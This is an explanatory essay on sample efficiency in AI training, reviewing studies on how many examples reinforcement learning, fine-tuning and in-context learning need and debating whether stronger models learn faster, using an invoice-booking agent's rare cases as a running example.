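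Part of the larger models' advantage follows from the training method. If all the answers in a group are wrong, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if all are right. For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes $G$ independent answers, the chance of a useful mixture is

$$1 - p^{G} - (1-p)^{G}$$

A model that solves a problem one time in five has an 83% chance of producing at least one correct answer in eight attempts. A model that solves it one time in a hundred has only an 8% chance, so it usually learns nothing from the problem, even though the problem counts as one example for both models.

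More attempts can partly make up for this. With 32 answers instead of eight, the weaker model's chance rises from 8% to 28%. Tan and colleagues varied the number of answers for the 7-billion-parameter models, and the highest number they tried, 32, gave the lowest failure rate for a given number of problems. A developer can use more computation to get more out of scarce examples, provided the model sometimes succeeds.

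Reusing examples helps too. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed but used smaller sets of problems, so the models saw each problem more often. Up to 25 passes over the same problems did no noticeable harm. At 100 passes, the models began to overfit, meaning they adapted to the training problems at the expense of new ones. This doesn't establish that 10 credit notes would be enough, because a run of 50,000 problems, counting repeats, would still include 2,000 different ones at 25 passes.

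### Agents of three sizes on the same tasks

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) compares agents on TravelPlanner, a test that asks an agent to plan a trip by searching for flights, hotels and restaurants. A plan succeeds only if it satisfies every requirement, including the budget and unstated rules of common sense, such as using only places that exist in the database.

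Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 1,198 successful traces from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same 1,000 travel requests. Each model went through the requests five times, making eight attempts at each request every time, for a total of 40,000 attempts. Before this training, none of the three succeeded on more than 0.1% of the test tasks.

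| Parameters | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.1% | 26.2 points | 28% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 47.0% | 34.8 points | 40% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 43.1 points | 54% |

The larger models gained more from both kinds of data. This doesn't reveal how many requests each needed to reach a given level, because Wu and colleagues varied the number of requests only for the 3-billion model. That model succeeded on 37.5% of tasks after training on 100 requests, 49.9% after 1,000 and 50.8% after 2,000. (These figures come from a different reward scheme, which starts with partial credit and later rewards only full success.)

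Under the same scheme, the 1.5-billion model reached 34.9% with 1,000 requests, slightly below the 3-billion model's result with 100. That is the closest this study comes to showing that a stronger model needs fewer examples, but it is one comparison, and the larger model was already ahead when reinforcement learning began. The training method also mattered. With an algorithm that explores more varied attempts, the smaller model reached 37.5% with 1,000 requests, matching the larger model's result with 100.

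Wu and colleagues note that leading models such as Kimi K2.5 succeed on less than 15% of TravelPlanner tasks. After training on the task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded more than twice as often. A company that can't collect training data for its unusual cases might therefore gain more from a weaker model that it can train than from a stronger one.

The difficulty of the examples also matters. When Wu and colleagues trained the 3-billion model on 1,000 hard requests alone, it succeeded on 25.9% of the test tasks, compared with 49.9% when they trained it on a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones. They attribute the lower score to a lack of successful attempts to learn from. A developer who trains an agent only on the most difficult documents could run into the same problem.

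### LIMI's 78 demonstrations

A much smaller dataset seemed to be enough in *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, September 2025), which fine-tuned the open model GLM-4.5 on 78 demonstrations. The model's score on AgencyBench, a test of long software and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 demonstrations from another collection raised the score to only 47.8%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that agents learn from carefully chosen demonstrations rather than from large amounts of data.

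The 78 demonstrations contain about 3.3 million tokens in total, because each is a full trace averaging 42,400 tokens. Four PhD students worked with GPT-5 on every request until it succeeded. GLM-4.5 therefore learned from a strong model's successful work, done with human help, and each example took a lot of work to produce.

Sixty of the requests came from the work of developers and researchers. The other 18 came from several thousand that GPT-5 wrote from code changes on GitHub. Xiao and colleagues chose the ones that best matched their two fields, software development and research work, which AgencyBench also covers.

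AgencyBench has only ten tasks, each with several parts. LIMI's team overlaps with the teams behind the benchmark and SII CLI, the harness used to record the demonstrations and run the test. Many of the research requests came from papers by members of the group. One of those papers is about how well models track people's changing mental states, and one AgencyBench task is to compare models on a dataset about the same subject. LIMI also illustrates its requests with a five-part project to build the board game Gomoku, which is one of the ten test tasks. If that project was among the 78 demonstrations, the model was trained on a tenth of the test.

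Results on benchmarks developed outside the group are much less striking. The last column below is the average of seven scores for tool use, programming and scientific computing, all measured in the SII CLI harness.

| Fine-tuning data | Demonstrations | AgencyBench | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1% | 42.1% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% | 45.6% |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 29.2% | 43.5% |
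| Web-agent collection | 7,610 | 36.7% | 32.4% |
| Code-agent collection | 10,000 | 47.8% | 38.0% |

The gain is 28.4 points on AgencyBench but 3.5 on the outside benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues report a larger improvement than 3.5 points, from 43.0% to 57.2%, but that average includes three AgencyBench measures. The 57.2% also seems to be a mistake, since the scores they list give 54.0% when averaged the same way.

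Much of what the model learned may have been how to work in the SII CLI harness. Without the harness, the original model averaged 48.7% on the outside benchmarks and the fine-tuned model averaged 50.0%. Both did worse with it, but the original model lost 6.5 points and the fine-tuned model lost only 4.4. Learning to use an unfamiliar harness from 78 demonstrations would still be useful, but it is a narrower achievement than learning to work as an agent in general.

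The comparison with 10,000 demonstrations doesn't show that fewer are better, because the two collections also differ in their tasks, tools and source models. Fine-tuning on two of the other collections made the model worse on AgencyBench, which suggests that they suited the test badly. A fairer comparison would use 78, 780 and several thousand demonstrations of the same kind. Xiao and colleagues had several thousand more requests in their pool, but they report no such test.

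GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller model fine-tuned on the same data as GLM-4.5, improved its AgencyBench score from 17.0% to 34.3%. It has 106 billion parameters, compared with 355 billion for GLM-4.5. Which model learned more depends on the measure. GLM-4.5 gained more points (28.4 against 17.3) and eliminated a larger share of its failures (52% against 21%), but GLM-4.5-Air doubled its score, while GLM-4.5's rose by about 60%. These results don't show how many demonstrations either model needed.

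### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that had already had extensive training in maths, on one maths problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

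The model trained on only one problem, but it attempted that problem more than a million times. It made 1,024 attempts at each step, and its score on new problems kept improving for well over 1,000 steps.

Finding the problem also took data. Wang, Yang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much the model's success on each varied during training. But the choice mattered little, since almost every problem they tried raised the MATH500 score by 30 points or more. The exceptions included two that the model hardly ever solved, so it got almost no reward from them.

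One of the effective problems is to find the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The solver has to work out a constant and then take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The untrained model usually got everything right up to the last step, and gave 12.7 as the final answer in 57.8% of attempts. The dataset's answer was 12.8, so training rewarded a slightly wrong number. Training on this problem still made the model much better at others.

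After training on this problem, the model solved almost 200 more MATH500 problems, most likely because training made it use abilities it already had. The problem itself is unlikely to have taught the model that much, because the model also improved in areas of maths that the problem didn't cover, and it kept improving long after it had learned to give the expected answer nearly every time.

A second experiment supports this. Wang, Yang and colleagues removed the reward and trained the model only to be less certain about its next word, which makes its attempts more varied. This training, with entropy loss alone, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points, nearly three quarters of the gain from training on the best single problem, although the model received no information about which answers were right.

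Some of the improvement came from the model learning to write its answers in the form expected by the program that marks them, which has to find each answer in the model's text. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that this may explain most of the gain from some of the problems, and that it explains a large part of the gain from the full set of 1,209. But some problems, including the one about the sail, brought improvement beyond this.

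Tan and colleagues saw overfitting after 100 passes over their problems, whereas here the model overfitted only after more than 100,000 passes over one problem. This is less surprising if most of the gain came from elicitation, because a model may need very little variety to start using an ability it already has, but more to acquire a new one.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one maths problem also improved models' performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem written to combine several subjects worked better than any natural one. The paper suggests that the range of skills in an example may matter more than the number of examples. A maths problem can't supply facts about biology, so the models must already have had the relevant knowledge.

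### How to tell elicitation from learning

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems but rewarded its answers at random. Its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. This suggests that only about a quarter of the 29.1-point gain depended on the rewards being right.

Random rewards can strengthen habits that a model already has, although they can't teach it which answers are correct. The Qwen models had a habit of reasoning by writing out computer code, which often led to correct answers, and training with random rewards made this habit more common. The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, which had different habits. An experiment on one family of models can therefore give a misleading idea of how much others would learn from the same data.

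The developer with credit notes could run a similar test. Suppose the agent books 40% of credit notes correctly, and 90% when its prompt includes five old credit notes with their correct entries. The developer could replace those entries with wrong ones and test the agent again. If it still books most new credit notes correctly, the examples mainly reminded it to look for a minus sign. If its success rate falls back toward 40%, the agent was using the content of the entries.

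Running the agent several times on a case before training can also help estimate how many examples it needs. If it succeeds in at least one of 20 attempts, it may already have the ability, and training may only need to make it more reliable. This evidence is weaker when the agent can succeed by luck. For example, an agent guessing at random between two accounts will usually pick the right one within a few tries.

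Elicitation can be all a company needs, because it doesn't matter to the supplier whether the agent learned the rule last week or in pretraining. It does matter to a developer who wants to predict how the agent will do on the next case, which the model may have to learn from scratch. For example, training with random rewards could not teach the model that a supplier's private code "K7" means 2% off for payment within seven days.

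### Coaching an agent with written hints

A person who knows why an agent failed can supply more information than a score does. In *Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao et al., 2025), people write hints about an agent's mistakes, and the agent is then trained to behave as though it could still see the hints.

An agent can become less accurate when its prompt includes hints it doesn't need. ToolQA is a test that requires looking things up in databases. An agent using Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters answered 96.9% of its questions correctly when the prompt held only the hints relevant to the current kind of question, but 88.4% when the prompt held the hints for all kinds. An agent that depends on notes for every rare case could have the same difficulty as the notes accumulate.

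The first round of training moves the initial hints from the prompt into the model's weights:

1. People write descriptions of the tools and advice on how to use them.
2. The agent works through the training tasks with the relevant hints in its prompt, and the system records each step.
3. A copy of the model trains to choose the same actions with most of the hints removed.

If $s$ is the trace so far, $a$ the next action and $h$ the hints, the aim is

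$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \approx \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, h)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to each action. This is known as context distillation. The new model learns from the old one's full set of probabilities, which contain more information than the single action that the old one took.

Later rounds deal with the mistakes that remain:

1. The agent attempts the training tasks again without hints, and people read some of the failed runs.
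2. For each type of mistake, they write a description and a hint on how to avoid it.
3. A language model uses the description to find every step at which the agent made that mistake.
4. The system inserts the hint at exactly those steps and has the agent choose again.
5. The model trains to make the improved choices without the hint.

So people have to write one hint for each type of mistake, no matter how often the agent makes it. Alakuijala and colleagues tested the method on ToolQA and on OfficeBench, which involves email, calendars and spreadsheets.

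| Agent | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, tool descriptions only | 61.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1, all hints in the prompt | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o, all hints in the prompt | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Coached Llama 3.1, after round 1 | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| After round 2 | 95.7% | 87.3% |
| After round 3 | 97.9% | 90.3% |

Between round 1 and round 3, coaching removed about three quarters of the remaining failures on ToolQA and more than two fifths on OfficeBench. This took 32 corrective hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench. Each hint took a person about 19 minutes, including reading failed runs and checking the results, so the total was roughly 10 hours for ToolQA and 8 for OfficeBench.

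The method used more data than the number of hints suggests. Round 1 used 7,107 recorded steps for ToolQA and 3,415 for OfficeBench, and it produced most of the improvement over the agent that had only tool descriptions. The hours above also exclude writing the initial hints. The researchers, who knew the system well, wrote the corrective hints themselves.

The corrections needed few examples. In round 2, the 14 ToolQA hints applied to 99 different steps, about seven per hint. In round 3, the 12 OfficeBench hints applied to 30 steps, fewer than three per hint. At most of these steps, the system had the agent choose several times to get more training material. Later rounds also mixed in complete runs of other tasks to keep the agent from getting worse at what it already did well.

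This is promising for rare cases, because a developer with three examples of a mistake could write a hint and train on it. But Alakuijala and colleagues report success over whole benchmarks, not for each hint, so some mistakes may have disappeared while others persisted. Many ToolQA test questions also differed from training questions only in names or dates. When the researchers held back whole types of question from training, the coached agent did slightly worse than GPT-4o, which scored 87.1%.

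The study trained only Llama 3.1 70B, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model would need fewer hints. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, another large model, received hints only in their prompts. A stronger model might make fewer types of mistake and so need fewer corrections, but the remaining mistakes could be harder to explain.

### Which studies compare weaker and stronger models?

Testing whether stronger models need fewer examples requires varying both the model and the amount of data, but most studies vary only one.

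| Study | Models trained | Amount of data varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Seven sizes of Qwen2.5, four of Llama 3 | Yes, at every size |
| Wu and colleagues | Three sizes of Qwen2.5 | Only for the 3-billion model |
| Xiao and colleagues | Two sizes of GLM-4.5 | No, apart from collections of a different kind |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with others as checks | Yes, from one problem to 1,209 |
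| Alakuijala and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Only by adding hints in each round |

The first three studies measure a model's strength by its size. None tests whether a newer model of the same size learns from fewer examples, although companies usually choose between generations. Tan and colleagues' comparison of Qwen with Llama suggests that differences between generations could be large.

Even the study that varies both model strength and the number of examples used thousands of problems from a familiar subject. Its results may not hold for the one to ten examples a developer has of a rare case. One model could need far fewer problems than another to improve at maths in general, but just as many to learn one unfamiliar rule.

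A more direct test would be to teach several models an invented rule, such as a discount code, and count the examples each one needs before it applies the rule correctly in, say, 95 of 100 new invoices. Because the rule is invented, the models could not have learned it in pretraining. The test would need many different rules, since a model might guess one by luck. It would also need invoices the rule doesn't cover, to catch a model that learns the code from two examples and then applies it to every supplier.

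## What could explain learning from few examples?

A stronger model might need fewer examples because it already knows more about the subject, benefits from practice at other tasks, checks its own attempts, or learned in training to pick up patterns from its prompt. Experiments support each explanation, but mostly in small models or people. Alternatively, stronger models may not learn any faster and may only have trained on more cases. If so, they would handle credit notes better than weaker models, but would have no advantage with a discount code that one supplier invented last month.

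### Prior knowledge

A learner that can rule out most possibilities in advance needs few examples to choose among the rest. Suppose each example rules out half of the remaining explanations for an unexpected minus sign. An agent that starts with 1,000 possible explanations needs ten examples, and one that starts with four needs two.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids spikes and a monster to fetch a key and reach a door. They then hid or changed familiar cues while keeping the layout and goal the same. For each version, 120 people played without instructions.

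| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the confusing background, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
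| Plain-block objects hidden among dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what keys and doors are for helped. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, compared with 42 of 120 people when both were plain blocks. But people lost even more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were or when similar things no longer looked alike. General assumptions about objects and similarity may be especially useful in rare cases, because they apply even where nobody has written down the specific facts.

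Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent with no prior knowledge of the world on a smaller game altered in similar ways. Most of the changes did not significantly affect the agent, so the altered games were not simply harder to see. It learned more slowly only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its neural network has a built-in bias toward visual similarity.

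Familiar pictures explain only part of the gap between people and this agent. On the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 inputs with the pictures and 6,500 without them, while the agent needed about 4 million either way. Even without the pictures, then, people needed about 600 times fewer inputs than the agent. They still knew how things fall and what arrow keys do, so the rest of the gap could come from that knowledge or from a better way of learning.

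Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, a robot could walk to a princess or look for hidden rewards in empty space. The 30 people who played went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. An invoice agent could similarly mistake a credit note for an invoice, because the two look alike and the agent has good reason to expect an invoice.

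### Transfer between abilities

Knowing about invoices helps with credit notes, but transfer can also come from training on quite different material. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They pretrained models of many sizes on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with models trained only on Python.

They then calculated how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed, without the English, to predict Python equally well. This amount is the effective data transferred, $D_T$:

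$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the amount of Python in the fine-tuning data, in characters, and $N$ is the number of parameters. For pretraining on English, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38. A model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python therefore gets

$$D_T = 19{,}000 \times 300{,}000^{0.18} \times 40{,}000{,}000^{0.38} \approx 19{,}000 \times 9.68 \times 774 \approx 142 \text{ million}$$

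By the formula, the English was worth about 475 times as much Python as the model received in fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues measured an advantage closer to 1,000 times in this case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two.

With the same fine-tuning data, a model ten times larger would get the equivalent of 342 million characters, which is $10^{0.38}$, or 2.4, times as much as the smaller model gets. The smaller model would need about 130 times more Python to match that.

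The larger model needs less Python data to reach a given level of performance because it starts further ahead, not because it learns faster. Doubling the Python data raises $D_T$ by 13% at every model size, because $2^{0.18}$ is about 1.13. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Tan and colleagues, however, larger models also improved more each time the data doubled.

According to the formula, the first few examples increase $D_T$ the most. Going from one character of Python to 300 multiplies it by 2.8, while going from 300 to 600 adds only 13%. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that this could explain why GPT-3 did better with a few examples in its prompt than with none. They call the estimate speculative because it applies the formula to a much larger model and about 100,000 times less data than they tested. It also treats examples in a prompt as if they were fine-tuning data.

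Pretraining on related data helps more. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, $k$ rose to 210,000 and $\alpha$ fell to 0.096. These values raise $D_T$ in the same example to 546 million characters, nearly four times the amount with English alone.

The formula holds only when fine-tuning data are scarce, which suits rare cases. With plenty of Python data, small models pretrained on English did worse than those without pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues tested transfer only to Python and did not test reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes a different formula with a "transfer gap" that remains however much pretraining a model gets. The gap would be large for a supplier's private code, since no other text explains what the code means.

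Training data can help a model learn a new task even if it contains no facts about that task. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on changing grid patterns before training it on ordinary text, maths or code. Each pattern followed a different hidden rule, which the model had to infer from the earlier part of the sequence. Training on about 160 million tokens of patterns made the later training 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and was more helpful than training on 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

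Most of that benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the model's attention layers, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones. This suggests that the model had learned a general skill for finding rules in a sequence. But the experiment measured how quickly a model learns during its main training, so it is evidence about total rather than marginal sample efficiency.

Some AI researchers expect transfer in agents too. They think that enough reinforcement learning in one domain will make reinforcement learning in another more efficient. The public evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, because AI companies publish few figures on how much data their training uses.

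### Checking and backtracking

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that already appears in some of a model's successful attempts. A model that notices a mistake and tries something else will succeed more often on the same problems, which gives it more successful attempts to learn from. This explanation links learning to error recovery more closely than the other three do, because the same habit also helps an agent correct its errors during a run.

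Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 give 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, started with similarly low scores. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of puzzles and Llama about 30%.

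Even before the reinforcement learning, Qwen often checked its results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama rarely did. Gandhi and colleagues tested whether these habits explained the models' different results by giving Llama some extra training before repeating the reinforcement learning.

| Llama's extra training | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Puzzle solutions with checking and backtracking | At least as good as Qwen |
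| The same habits, but only wrong solutions | As good as with correct solutions |
| Solutions with empty or meaningless reasoning | 30–35% |
| Maths texts rich in these habits | About as good as Qwen |
| Maths texts with little trace of them | Limited improvement |

The meaningless reasoning included filler of the same length as the real solutions, so longer answers alone don't explain the improvement. Wrong solutions worked just as well as correct ones, so access to correct answers doesn't explain it either. Reinforcement learning then supplied information about which answers were right. The maths texts came to 8.3 million tokens, very little compared with pretraining.

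Gandhi and colleagues also looked for these habits in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. It showed more of them overall than the 3-billion-parameter model but still rarely backtracked, so a larger model won't necessarily have the habit that mattered most here.

Countdown is a favourable test because the player can see at once whether a result equals the target. An agent that misreads a supplier's code may have nothing to check its reading against. The study also gave both models the same large supply of practice problems. It shows that Llama learned more from them once it had the right habits, but it doesn't show that a few problems would have been enough.

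### Learning to learn from the prompt

In-context learning emerged in language models without developers setting out to build it in. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked whether it could come from the way rare items occur in training data. A rare name that appears once in an article often appears there again. A model that has hardly ever seen the name can't have memorised what tends to follow it, but it can use what followed it earlier in the article. Training on many such names gives the model a lot of practice at this.

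To test this, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence contained eight labelled characters, then a ninth for the model to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the label in its weights or copy it from earlier in the sequence if the same character had appeared there.

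The model then got four examples each of two characters it had never seen, with arbitrary labels, and had to label another example of one of them. It could do this only through in-context learning.

The models developed in-context learning only if characters in the training data came in bursts, so that one often appeared several times in the same sequence, and if there were many different characters, each rare. Increasing the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 strengthened in-context learning and weakened memorisation. Older network designs trained on the same data did not develop in-context learning at all.

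A more uneven distribution was not always better. Chan and colleagues made the $x$-th most common character appear with probability

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{s}}$$

When $s$ was 0, all characters were equally rare and the models used only the context. As $s$ increased, a few characters became very common, and the models memorised those but got worse at in-context learning. At $s = 1$, they did well at both memorising and in-context learning. The most common of the 12,800 characters then made up about 10% of the data, and the 10,000th most common about 0.001%. Word frequencies in many languages follow roughly the same pattern.

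The models did not memorise the rare characters at any value of $s$. If language models behave similarly, an agent may be unable to recall a rare case from training but still handle it when the prompt contains an example.

Studies of language models provide similar evidence. *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* (2023) identified the pretraining texts that most improved a language model's in-context learning. These texts contained more rare tokens than others and made distant context harder for the model to use, but they were no closer in subject to the test tasks. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studied induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Whether induction heads form seems to depend on how often patterns repeat within a text and how reliably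 each pattern continues the same way.

*LongTail-Swap* (2025) comes closest to the situation of a developer with one example. It tested small language models on words that had appeared fewer than eight times in their training data. Almost every model scored better when the prompt included one training sentence containing the word. The same addition usually lowered scores for more common words, so an example that helps with a rare case can hurt performance on other cases.

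More training doesn't always strengthen in-context learning. In a synthetic task, *Dual Process Learning* (2024) found that a model's ability to use context for unfamiliar tokens faded as ordinary training continued. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) suggests this may happen because a model eventually memorises items it first handled through context. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) found that training data with many rare cases help a model recognise which task it faces when conditions change, but make it generalise less well, especially when data are scarce.

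These studies explain how in-context learning can arise. They don't test whether it is why a newer commercial model needs fewer examples than an older one.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Suppose a stronger model needs two examples to learn how to book an unusual document and a weaker one needs ten. A developer could change one thing at a time and see whether the gap shrinks.

| Explanation | Change to the test that should shrink the gap |
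|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Replace accounting terms and familiar layouts with meaningless symbols, keeping the rule the same |
| Transfer | Give the weaker model extra practice at finding rules in tasks unrelated to accounting |
| Checking and backtracking | Remove the supplier's statement and anything else the agent could check its work against |
| In-context learning | Fine-tune both models on the examples instead of putting them in the prompt |

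The explanations can work together, so more than one change could shrink the gap. For instance, an agent can use knowledge of accounting to decide what to check. The symbols would also have to be chosen carefully, because a model may split unfamiliar ones into awkward tokens and do worse for that reason alone.

### Have stronger models simply seen more cases?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the video version of his June 2026 essay on sample efficiency, Dwarkesh Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from data. He thinks AI companies have mainly widened and improved the data they train on. He counts reinforcement learning as part of this, because it uses computation to find good solutions and then trains the model to reproduce them.

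That process works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. Patel argues that companies therefore have to buy demonstrations from human experts for each skill. As evidence, he cites job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, two firms that supply training data and seek people for tasks such as turning old documents into polished Word files or writing realistic securities filings. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

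Wider coverage could look like better learning. Suppose a type of document makes up one in a million of those a developer might collect. A model trained on 100,000 documents has about a 10% chance of having seen one, and a model trained on 10 million is almost certain to have seen several:

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.10, \qquad 1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.99995$$

The second model might then need only a brief reminder where the first needs a full explanation, even if both learn equally fast. Longer training could have a similar effect. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that models learn rare tokens much later in training than common ones.

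Patel also notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Rivals can copy a model's outputs through its public interface but can't copy hidden training methods, so he infers that data drive most of the progress. This inference is weaker than it looks, because training on a strong model's answers also passes on the benefits of whatever made that model strong, including any improvement in how it learns.

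Coverage can't explain all of the experiments above. Chan and colleagues' models labelled characters they had never seen. Hernandez and colleagues also checked whether Python hidden in their English text could explain the transfer. Their larger models did about as well on Python as if 0.3% of the text had been Python, so they added that much. If the text had already contained the same amount, the effective amount of Python would have doubled, but it rose by a factor of 4.5. They concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from English.

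More varied training data may itself make a model better at learning new things. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, adding more kinds of rare characters improved the models' performance on characters outside the training data. So Patel could be right that companies mostly add data but wrong to conclude that this doesn't make models better at learning.

### Do people learn from less data?

Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He puts the ratio at close to a million to one, though at 10 trillion tokens it would be 50,000 to one. He also says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours.

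*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most such comparisons are unfair. A teenager comes to driving after nearly two decades of seeing, moving and dealing with other people, so the 20 hours are closer to fine-tuning than to training from scratch. By the essay's estimate, a 12-year-old's eyes have also sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading model's text data contain:

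$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{7}\ \text{bits per second} \times 2 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds}}{4 \times 10^{13}\ \text{tokens} \times 4\ \text{bits per token}} = \frac{2.4 \times 10^{15}}{1.6 \times 10^{14}} = 15$$

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the essay disputes, replied in its comments. He points out that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else, although nearly all the sensory data in such estimates are visual. Patel makes the same argument. It is a good objection to counting bits of sensory data, but it leaves open whether the kind of experience matters, since a blind child can still act on the world, ask questions and get corrected.

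Evolution could also have given people a head start. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the equivalent of a leading model's weights. He thinks evolution more likely shaped how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The essay partly agrees but argues that AI developers would have to use computation to find similar rewards.

The brain's size is another possible advantage. According to the essay, the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, roughly 15 times the rumoured parameter count of a leading model. But by the Chinchilla formula, size alone can't explain why models need thousands of times more data. Byrnes finds the theory that brains are enormous language models coherent, though he rejects it because the two differ in many other ways, including that brains keep learning throughout life.

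According to the essay, methods that get more out of each real experience should also bring gains. EfficientZero V2, for example, learns a model of a video game and uses it to plan ahead. With about two hours of real play per game, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games. On Private Eye, one of the other 11, it scored 100 points, while people scored about 70,000. Private Eye requires long exploration before any reward, and people's prior knowledge should help most in games like this.

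Byrnes objects to counting only real experience when comparing such systems with people. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself, played 40 million games. He argues that even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest, the 40 million would still matter for understanding how it learned. For a company with 10 credit notes, however, imagined practice requires only computation, so the useful count is the number of real examples.

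Byrnes argues that no existing general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. The essay's author replied with an estimated 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is still hundreds of times longer than 30 hours, though this system would not have had the 18 years of other experience.

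### How much does the next example teach?

Most of these comparisons concern total sample efficiency, but rare cases depend on marginal efficiency. Patel's one claim about marginal efficiency is that even a pretrained AI needs a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person doesn't. He gives no measurement of how many demonstrations a model needs. AI companies' spending on expert data is some evidence for his view, but they may be paying for high reliability across a whole profession. That could take a lot of data even if the model learned most of what it needed from the first few examples.

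The essay gives the opposite impression when it says that a leading model can often learn a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once. It offers no measurements for this either, but the claim fits GPT-3's ability to learn text tasks from a few examples in its prompt. It also fits the coaching study by Alakuijala and colleagues, in which each of the later corrections needed only a few recorded steps.

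The two sides seem to have lessons of different sizes in mind. "K7 means 2% off for payment within seven days" is a single rule, and a model can apply it once someone has written it down. A professional securities filing involves thousands of small decisions, many of which experts would struggle to put into words. Patel's account is more plausible for rare cases of the second kind, such as a disputed invoice that calls for legal judgement.

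People also normally remember what they learn, an advantage that the number of examples doesn't measure. An accountant who has learned the K7 rule can apply it to later cases, whereas an agent may need its harness to supply the rule again in every run. Byrnes counts this kind of continual learning among the differences between brains and language models, and the essay also regards it as a missing capability.

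Inefficient learning matters more for rare cases than for common ones. Patel points out that AI companies can afford to train models very inefficiently because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. If collecting data and training a model on a task costs €10,000 and the task comes up a million times, the cost is one cent per use. For a supplier's code that comes up 20 times, the cost is €500 per use, and the company would do better to have a person book those invoices.

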